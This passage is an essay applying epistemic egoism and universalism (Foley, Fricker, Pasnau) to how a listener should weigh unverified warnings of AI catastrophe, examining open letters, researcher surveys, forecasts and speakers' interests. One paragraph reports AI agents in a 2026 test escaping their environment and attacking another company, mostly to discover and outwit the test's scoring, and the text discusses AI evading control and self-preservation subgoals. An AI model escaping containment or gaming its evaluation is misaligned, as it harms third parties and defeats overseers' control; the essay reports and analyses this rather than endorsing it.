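Pasnau (2014), in *Disagreement and the value of self-trust*, uses a stricter definition of peers, under which each person must have good reason to treat the other as equally well informed and reliable. Anonymous does not qualify, since the reader has no such reason. An egoist would prefer Pasnau's definition and a universalist would prefer Peter's, so a rule such as "give peers equal weight" does not settle their dispute.

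### Pasnau's defence of self-trust

Pasnau tries to explain why people find it so hard to give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. In his example, Mike and Elinor disagree about whether a government should tax the rich to help the poor. Each thinks the other equally intelligent and well informed, and each has heard the other's reasons. Pasnau assumes that in at least some cases like this, both people must suspend judgement if they are to pursue the truth rationally. But he thinks neither Mike nor Elinor would do wrong by keeping their political views.

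His explanation is that self-trust is valuable in itself, not just as a way of getting more true beliefs. He imagines Maureen, an intelligent and well-informed woman who is confident in her own judgement. He suggests that her confidence would still be worth something even if it supported a thoroughly false and irrational view of the world.

Pasnau defends only what he calls the weak hypothesis, that it is sometimes not wrong to give a disagreeing peer significantly less weight than oneself. The strong hypothesis says that it is sometimes wrong to suspend judgement because a peer disagrees. Pasnau thinks this goes too far, because there would be something admirable about a person who suspended judgement on every controversial question. He also points out that someone persuaded by the argument for equal weight would be trusting herself by following it.

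Much of Pasnau's evidence is how people react to the demand for equal weight. Philip Pettit called the consequences "objectionably self-abasing", and Adam Elga spoke of "spinelessness". Pasnau admits that such reactions may show only people's deep tendency towards irrationality, which philosophers should resist. The reactions are quite good evidence of what people value, but much weaker evidence of what people ought to believe.

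Pasnau therefore adds an argument about alienation. A person who feels the force of her opponent's reasons and then suspends judgement is following her own view of the evidence. But Elinor may be unmoved by Mike's appeal to property rights. To give his view equal weight, she would have to separate her confidence from how the question looks to her, without understanding what makes his position attractive. Pasnau thinks nobody should blame her for refusing.

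Anonymous offers no reasons, so anyone who gives weight to his beliefs must do it without understanding why he holds them. This alienation would be a strong argument for extreme egoism if it were always a serious problem, but most people feel no loss when they accept a passer-by's word about the time. Understanding matters more for political and moral convictions than for the age of a tower, where people mainly want the right answer.

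Pasnau also considers the objection that the value of self-trust is the wrong kind of reason for a belief, because it does not make the belief more likely to be true. Fricker makes a similar objection to respect as a reason for belief. Pasnau replies that evidence alone does not determine how much evidence a belief needs. Few people think one should believe whatever is 51 per cent likely, and few would wait for certainty, so some other value must help set the threshold.

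The point about thresholds is fair, but a threshold of 75 per cent applies equally to Mike's opinion and Elinor's. It can explain why both should suspend judgement when the evidence is balanced, but not why Elinor may count her own opinion for more than Mike's when she has good reason to think him just as reliable.

Pasnau accepts that his view conflicts with evidentialism, the principle that people should always proportion their beliefs to their evidence. Being more confident than the evidence supports can lose a person money on a bet. Suppose the reader's total evidence makes it 73 per cent likely that the nave is older, but she remains 80 per cent confident out of self-trust. She would pay up to 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if the nave is older, although on her evidence it is worth only 73p. The value of her self-trust may compensate her for overpaying, but it does not raise the value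 of the ticket.

The conflict is less severe if she changes her confidence by degrees. *Principles of disagreement, the practical case for epistemic self-trust* (2020) describes self-trust as optimism that the practices by which one forms beliefs are reliable. It argues that principles requiring people to revise their beliefs when others disagree all prohibit further reliance on the practices that produced the disputed beliefs. Such a principle would be hard to combine with optimism about one's own judgement. But a reader who drops from 80 to 73 per cent after learning of Anonymous's opinion still relies on her own view of the masonry and gives it much more weight than his.

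## What a listener can check about those who warn of AI catastrophe

Unlike Foley's Anonymous, most people who warn of AI catastrophe have a name, training and a record that a listener can look up. She usually can't establish whether they are reliable about this particular question, so their warnings remain unverified. But she can check what they claim, who disagrees with them, what they stand to gain and how similar forecasts have turned out.

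### What the warnings claim

In 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, considers it a forerunner of an October 2025 letter signed by more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports developing it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely.

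Many of the warnings of 2026 come from people who build the systems. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress. The Decoder points out that the signatories did not ask for a pause and do not all agree.

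The open letter from frontier lab employees does not mention extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was sensible because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, thinks the letter is too soft. He says experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse would close it.

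In September, one of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Coxon's period ends around 2030 and Hubinger's around 2036, but the newspaper's summary gives the 10 per cent as a figure for "this decade".

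Such slips matter because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a probability of extinction means little without its time span and assumptions. The paper also distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, so someone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors too.

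On 28 September, 22 researchers published a paper about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress would take months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their reasoning. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do this work, many copies could run at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers to help build better systems. Humans might have little oversight of this process and might permanently lose control of the resulting systems.

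The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, quotes the paper as saying that losing control could, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction. But the paper also says that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists some of the obstacles the paper mentions, such as limited computing power, long training runs and diminishing returns.

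### Who disagrees, and with which step

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from below 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes the lower estimate to Yann LeCun and the higher one to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

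Sceptics reject different parts of the argument. Some of the experts Field surveyed thought that current methods would never produce general intelligence. One wrote that language models have no motives or objectives of their own. Another objected to assuming that a trend will never level off. Others thought that AI is dangerous but expected the harm to come from unethical companies or from gradual changes such as rising inequality.

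Experts also disagree about what the automation of AI research shows. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes one group of observers who see an early stage of runaway self-improvement and another who see something more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites systems that can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but denies that these results demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about the latest systems, or they may have joined those companies because they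 already expected rapid progress.

### What surveys of researchers found

AI Impacts, a research group, published the largest recent survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them.

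In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher.

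These estimates cover loss of human control as well as extinction. A respondent could answer 30 per cent while thinking extinction almost impossible, if they thought humans might survive but lose all control over their future. The answers are also too old to reflect the events of 2026.

Nobody knows what the other 90 per cent of those invited would have said. If only 20 per cent of them would have given a chance of at least 10 per cent, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 per cent rather than 51. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Her team found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 round at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people could still have been more likely to reply than unworried people in the same group.

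In the 2023 round, according to IFLScience, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave this outcome a more than 10 per cent chance, depending on how the survey team worded the question.

Other surveys define catastrophe much more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

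Field's survey was smaller, with 111 respondents from about 1,090 invitations. Of these respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate them. Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. For example, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

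The people least familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be the least worried. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

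The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Someone who can explain transubstantiation is more likely than most people to be Catholic, but that does not show that learning the term makes people Catholic. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a fellowship in AI safety, so they were already well read and worried. The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer.

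Field gave each respondent a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a neutral news article. Respondents' views hardly changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The survey asked what they want rather than what they expect. A researcher could favour slowing or stopping while thinking catastrophe unlikely, so we can infer little from this result about how probable they think it is.

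### Judging the arguments

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree about a subject she cannot judge for herself. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

He did not expect novices to understand every argument. But a novice may notice that one expert answers the other's objections while the other doesn't answer hers, which is some sign that she knows more. However, a good debater can seem to know more without being right.

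A listener can do somewhat better with the case for AI catastrophe, because she can split it into steps and check the evidence for each. The first step is that AI systems are taking over AI research. GovAI's summary cites Anthropic's report that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The change is large, but the figures are the company's own. The next step is that this automation will lead to explosive progress, and the summary claims only preliminary evidence for it.

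The third step is that AI systems will escape human control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the groups found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and outwit it. This is good evidence that a company can lose control of its systems for a time. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, that AI systems would kill everyone, and no incident so far has come close to testing that.

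### Agreement and credentials

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories. By the next day, it had 1,224. Of the first 1,134, 267 appear only as "Anonymous" with the name of an employer, so a reader knows hardly more about them than about Foley's Anonymous, even though the total looks like strong agreement.

According to an early count quoted by thezvi, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. These low percentages do not show that the rest disagree, because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, and many employees may not have seen the letter. But the signatories' views are not independent, because they work in a few companies, often in the same teams, and read much of the same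 research.

A large number of opinions can add little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' figure matches the researchers' median. But the models are trained on human writing, which probably includes reports of earlier surveys, so their agreement may be mostly repetition.

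Credentials do not settle the matter, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have the same prize and disagree. It is also unclear which credentials are relevant. Field argues that skill at building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, and the safety researchers he surveyed knew somewhat less about machine learning than the other respondents. Experts on AI safety are not necessarily experts on what could kill every human being, which also depends on biology, politics and war. A listener has to take somebody else's word for whether the safety researchers are reliable, as the patient did with her doctor.

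### Interests on both sides

People often suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful. Even the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 letter, says that insiders' predictions should be treated with some scepticism because large companies gain from hype. Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

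Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a denial, because he gave up a job at a leading company, but a sincere person can still be mistaken. Other people who warn of catastrophe stand to gain from their warnings, or at least work in a field that depends on them. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, warned in September of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he was announcing that he had joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that danger.

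The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. It says that it found them through its own contacts and that the sample is not representative. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. Nanda says he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk, which is a coherent reason to stay but also a convenient one for a well-paid employee.

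The companies' actions are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the summer's incidents but are also said to be working on more powerful models. This work does not necessarily mean that their leaders disbelieve the warnings, because a company that stopped alone could fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem. Irving thinks that the companies exaggerate the difficulty and could simply stop.

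Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. In 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns in public. Suppose that 60 per cent of employees would speak out if there were a serious danger, and 30 per cent would do so even if there were not. A warning from one of them is then twice as likely if the danger is real. If confidentiality agreements silence half of those who would have spoken in each case, the rates fall to 30 and 15 per cent, and a warning is still twice as likely if the danger is real. But silence becomes weaker evidence that there is no danger. Without the agreements, an employee's silence is 0.57 times as likely if there is a danger as if there is not (40 ÷ 70). With them, it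 is 0.82 times as likely (70 ÷ 85), which is much closer to 1, the ratio at which silence would be no evidence at all.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave his figure of less than 1 per cent, and Meta has good reason to oppose strict rules on AI. In Field's survey, people working in industry were the most likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers were by far the least likely. Both answers suit the people who gave them. Some writers on each side also have books to sell. A listener who discounts every interested opinion will therefore have few opinions left and will not have learned which side is right.

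### What a track record can show

Forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Nobody yet knows which date is right, but researchers would not keep choosing earlier dates if progress had been as slow as they expected.

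The 2024 answers also give a reason to distrust any single date. When the survey team asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the typical answer was 2098, 56 years later. The team could not fully explain the gap.

Scored forecasts provide better evidence. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Participants gave probabilities for events in the next few years as well as for human extinction by 2100. One short-term question asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Forecasters score better the more probability they gave to what happened, so the experts did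 better here, although both groups were badly wrong.

The superforecasters had also given a lower median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about 0.4 per cent compared with about 3 per cent for the AI experts. The Olympiad result bears on only part of the question of which group is right about extinction. Suppose someone puts the chance of vastly superhuman AI at 80 per cent, the chance that it would then escape control at 50 per cent, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 25 per cent. Her estimate of extinction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10 per cent. If vastly superhuman AI arrives, her estimate rises only to 12.5 per cent. Someone who puts each of the three chances at 10 per cent has an estimate of 0.1 per cent, which would rise to 1 per cent. Rapid progress should therefore change the minds of people who doubted the pace much more than those of people who doubt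 the later steps.

Forecasters also cannot build up a track record on extinction itself. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10 per cent chance in the next decade and another gives it 1 per cent. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent, so survival would favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1.

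The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and measures how accurate their forecasts are. In the spring of 2026, it asked them about an AI disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Bloomberg journalists, in an article that appears in Greek on insider.gr, call the panel the best attempt at such forecasts that they know of. They conclude that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, that it probably will not, and that the odds are still worryingly high. The panel's results can show who is good at predicting AI progress, but its members have no record of predicting disasters on that scale.

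### Whether anyone should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. There are no similar past cases for extinction from AI, and no such theory. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody has shown to be accurate about events of this kind. In a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI will probably spread through society slowly, as electricity did. They recommend policies that make society more resilient and would be useful under many assumptions about the future.

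Their criticism applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody has shown that a 10 per cent estimate is reliable, the same is true of LeCun's figure of less than 1 per cent. Governments also have to decide whether to slow AI development, and doing nothing makes sense only if they think the danger is small enough to accept. Resilience may be worth having whatever the probability of catastrophe, but an expensive measure such as a long pause is harder to justify without some estimate of that probability.

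A listener may not need an exact probability to decide what policy to support. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, asks what a non-expert can do with the AI Impacts results, in which a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He takes the spread to show that the field cannot agree on anything. One reader replied that a 2 or a 17 per cent chance of human extinction would call for much the same policy, because both are far too high. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that the true figure is in that range, but Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that nobody has shown it to be as high as 2 per cent.

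Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, a listener who takes their low estimates of the risk as a reason not to restrict AI has misread them, because those estimates assume the restrictions will happen.

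## How each view weighs unverified warnings about AI

Some philosophers now discuss when people should defer to AI systems, as in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), but nobody seems to have published work applying the dispute between egoists and universalists to warnings about AI. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from what Foley, Zagzebski, Fricker and Huemer say about other people's beliefs in general, and any of the four might reject the inference.

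### An unnamed engineer

One signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, listed Anthropic as their employer but gave no name. Their comment, which akrolsmir copied along with the list of signatories, claims that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. Suppose the signatory is an engineer, and someone who knows nothing else about them reads the comment.

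Fricker's egoist would separate the engineer's report from his colleagues' prediction. The listener can believe his report of what people at the company are debating if she has reason to think he works there, since an employee is well placed to know. She can also compare it with other accounts. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, draws on interviews with a dozen employees and describes similar discussions in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

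She has no such grounds for trusting the prediction, because she doesn't know whether the engineer or his colleagues are any good at forecasting. She comes to believe that some insiders expect to lose control of AI soon, but she is no more inclined to expect it herself.

Universalists give the prediction some weight, but they differ on how much. A full-weight universalist may believe that AI will escape control within four years, unless she has a defeater. She will find one quickly, since other strangers on the same list are less alarmed. An unnamed Meta employee, for example, thinks that people have exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of the latest models. Foley would add that if the listener already thinks AI will stay under control, her own opinion defeats the reason the engineer's prediction would have given her. A modest universalist would let the prediction raise her probability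 of such an escape a little, perhaps from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

Foley's case for trusting strangers is strongest for ordinary beliefs, which people form using similar eyesight, memory and common sense. On his view, a listener has reason to trust an engineer who warns about AI because she trusts herself and he resembles her. But she probably has little trust in her own forecasts about technology that nobody has built yet, so the resemblance may give her little reason to trust his.

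Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic and signed under his own name, writes that a year ago he wrote his own code, and that he now gives instructions to Claude, the company's AI system, which runs experiments for him. He knows this from memory, so a universalist can believe him by default, and an egoist can believe him because people seldom misremember how they spent the past year. Cloud also expects that AI development may one day involve almost no human input. The listener has much less reason to take his word for this forecast. Default trust supports the observations in a warning much better than the forecasts.

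### A letter with a thousand signatures

According to Fortune (2026), the 1,134 signatories asked for help building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". That is much weaker than a warning of catastrophe, but a listener may mistake each signature for such a warning.

They differ widely about the danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe that the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that slowing AI deliberately could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see that does not include a negotiated slowdown soon. A universalist can count all four in favour of having the option to slow down, but only Clyde's comment gives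 much support to the view that disaster is likely without that option.

She must also ask how independent they are. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 (47 per cent) work at Anthropic. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the letter's language, and thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees who knew that their employer approved risked less by signing than those who expected trouble, so their signatures are weaker evidence of strong conviction. The Straits Times quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote of Jacob Coxon's resignation, "It's what we've all been saying." This suggests that Coxon's warning in September and his colleagues' earlier signatures came partly from the same conversations.

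People can agree for a common reason without copying each other. If fifty residents of a street smell gas from the same leak, their agreement makes it very unlikely that anyone imagined the smell, but fifty residents are no better than five at predicting whether a house will explode. Similarly, a thousand employees can confirm that AI systems are doing more of their companies' research. If they all infer from this that AI will soon escape control, their inference is only as good as the reasoning they share.

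An egoist would begin with the signatories' jobs. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Fricker's egoist can accept the letter's claim about how close the companies think they are to automating AI research, because the chief scientists are in a position to know what their companies believe. She will not accept the claim that governments can build effective tools for slowing AI on the same grounds, because that depends on diplomacy and inspection as well as computer science. For her, the recruiter's signature adds almost no support to either claim. A universalist gives the signature weight by default, but only a little after allowing for shared sources.

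The number of signatures is better evidence about politics. Thezvi writes that the support increased his hope of survival because it showed that so many people would sign such a letter. Both an egoist and a universalist can agree, since a signature on a request is direct evidence that someone is willing to make it.

### Two famous researchers who disagree

Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that Yoshua Bengio thinks development of the most advanced AI should slow down so that society can prepare. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. Suppose a listener has no view of her own and learns only this much.

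Fricker's egoist would first ask whether the award shows expertise on the question at issue. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), like Field's later survey, denies that skill at building AI makes someone an expert on its safety. If this is right, the award gives the egoist little reason to believe either of them about a takeover, and if it is wrong, she has equally good reason to believe both. Either way, she must look for something else that distinguishes them.

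A universalist can't settle the question by default either. Foley thinks the opinions of two unknown people who disagree tend to cancel out, and fame doesn't break the tie if both are equally famous. Zagzebski would let the listener favour the one whose thinking she admires more, provided her admiration survives reflection. But if the listener admires Bengio because he sounds worried, or LeCun because he sounds confident, her admiration is better evidence about her own temperament than about AI.

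LeCun and Bengio also disagree less than it seems. TVW quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will determine what information people receive. Mediafax reports that Bengio also warns about the concentration of technological power, and describes the race between the United States and China as a fight for domination. So although their opposing views on an AI takeover offset each other, both experts warn about a few people controlling AI. Both an egoist who accepts their credentials and a universalist, who doesn't need those credentials, can count this agreement as evidence.

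### Warnings and reassurances

Universalism seems well suited to warnings about an event that has never happened, because a universalist can give a warning some weight without first seeing a record of correct predictions. Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so an egoist who insists on one will never give weight to anyone's warning about it.

A universalist who gives default weight to warnings of an AI catastrophe must also give it to people who believe there will be none. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, AI researchers backed Coxon's warning of extinction and the Pentagon rejected it. If the universalist knows nothing about the people on each side, she has no reason to favour the warning. To choose between them, she has to find out who has relevant training, who has seen the systems and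 who has an interest in the outcome, which an egoist would have told her to do from the beginning.

The universalist might reply that warnings deserve more weight because the people who give them have noticed something. If one person in a house smells gas and nine do not, the nine may be in other rooms. Similarly, an engineer who has watched an AI system break out of a test knows something that most people who feel safe do not, which is a good reason to believe his account of the test. But LeCun has seen much of the same evidence as Bengio and draws a different, reassuring conclusion from it, so the comparison with the gas leak does not help her choose between their forecasts.

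Warnings and reassurances cancel out most neatly when they answer a yes-or-no question. Many people instead give a probability, which isn't always clearly a warning or a reassurance. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20 per cent. That figure would alarm a listener who had thought the chance was 1 per cent but reassure one who had thought it was 50 per cent.

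Differing probability estimates also don't cancel out as opposite answers do. Suppose one stranger puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. A listener who trusts them equally could take the simple average, which is about 5 per cent, or the geometric mean of their odds, which treats equal ratios as equal distances and gives about 1 per cent. Both results are at least ten times the lower estimate. So universal trust makes it hard for her to ignore the risk just because someone else has reassured her, even though she still doesn't know which stranger is right.

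### Who speaks and who stays silent

Foley's reader has a list of everything that Anonymous believes, but someone hearing about AI risk has only what people chose to say and what others chose to repeat. Ghaffary reports that Coxon's posts received more than 100 million views, although he was a little-known rank-and-file employee. An employee who felt fairly relaxed about AI would not have attracted nearly so much attention.

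If worried people speak up more often than others, a listener's impression can be badly distorted. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think the danger is serious, and 50 of them say so in public. Of the other 900, only nine say publicly that they disagree. About 85 per cent of the opinions the listener hears are then warnings, although only 10 per cent of the employees are worried. If she gives equal weight to everyone she hears, her view will reflect the employees who speak up more than the workforce as a whole.

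Employees also face pressure not to give warnings. Of the 13 current and former employees who complained about confidentiality agreements in 2024, six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The group asked companies not to make agreements that ban criticism about risks. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public within the next year, which gives employees who own shares another reason to be discreet. If senior people sound calmer in the press than in private, as Coxon claims in posts reproduced by Zeteo, their public reassurances are also a biased sample.

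These pressures work in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily balance. To correct for them, the listener would need to know roughly how often worried and unworried employees speak. She would learn more from a confidential survey of everyone at a company than from another thousand signatures, because the survey would include the people who had never thought of signing anything.

The arguments people hear can also be a biased sample. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, worries about selection effects in which arguments people discover and spread. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years developing the case for it, and an organisation such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) can employ them to do it. Someone who finds the idea far-fetched will usually work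 on something else. A listener may therefore hear ten careful arguments for danger and two hasty replies, even if equally careful replies were possible. Sempere still regards the risk as important, but he objects to people treating catastrophe as almost certain.

An egoist is less likely to judge a warning by how many people voice it, because she gives no weight to speakers whose reliability she has not established. But she too can judge only the experts and arguments that reach her, so checking credentials does not account for experts who kept quiet.

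### What would satisfy an egoist

Egoism has the advantage of filtering out baseless alarms. If a man in the street announces that the world will end on Friday, a universalist must give his belief some initial weight, although she will soon find a reason to discount it. An egoist can disregard his belief without such a reason.

However, an egoist who believes only people who have already predicted an extinction correctly will reject every warning, true or false. This rule spares her false alarms, but it is useless for telling which warnings are true.

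Fricker's conditions for deferring are less strict, because training, research and position can count in addition to a track record. Since the danger from AI involves several topics, her egoist can trust different people about different parts of it. People who build AI are experts on what their systems do now. Forecasters who have often correctly predicted when AI would pass a test have shown that they can judge the speed of progress. Safety researchers may know best how an AI system could evade control. None of these people have shown that they can tell whether uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, so on that question the egoist must rely on her own assessment of the arguments.

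Sempere warns that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts add uncertainty. This is a good objection to being 80 per cent sure of doom, but it doesn't justify being almost sure of safety, because someone who is unsure about each step shouldn't be almost certain of either outcome.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now at the AI Now Institute, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, Mediafax reports. She warns instead that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. An egoist has reason to prefer warnings like Khlaaf's, because engineers can test how often a model makes mistakes before anyone connects it to a reactor. But the lack of evidence counts equally against confident predictions that AI will not cause extinction. Egoists who apply Khlaaf's standard fairly will disregard both forecasts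 and keep whatever probability of extinction they assigned before.

She can also check the smaller claims that speakers make. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent and severe human disempowerment, so his statement overstates what the researchers said about extinction. An egoist may count the slip as slight evidence that Scher is careless with figures, and a universalist may count it as a partial defeater. Dismissing everything else he says because of it would be unreasonable, since journalists with no particular wish to alarm anyone make the same mistake.

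### Acting without believing

An egoist who does not believe a warning may still have good reason to act on it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000 units. On average, it saves more than it costs whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.5 per cent believes the loss will almost certainly not happen, but she should still take the precaution because it saves her 5 units on average and costs only 1.

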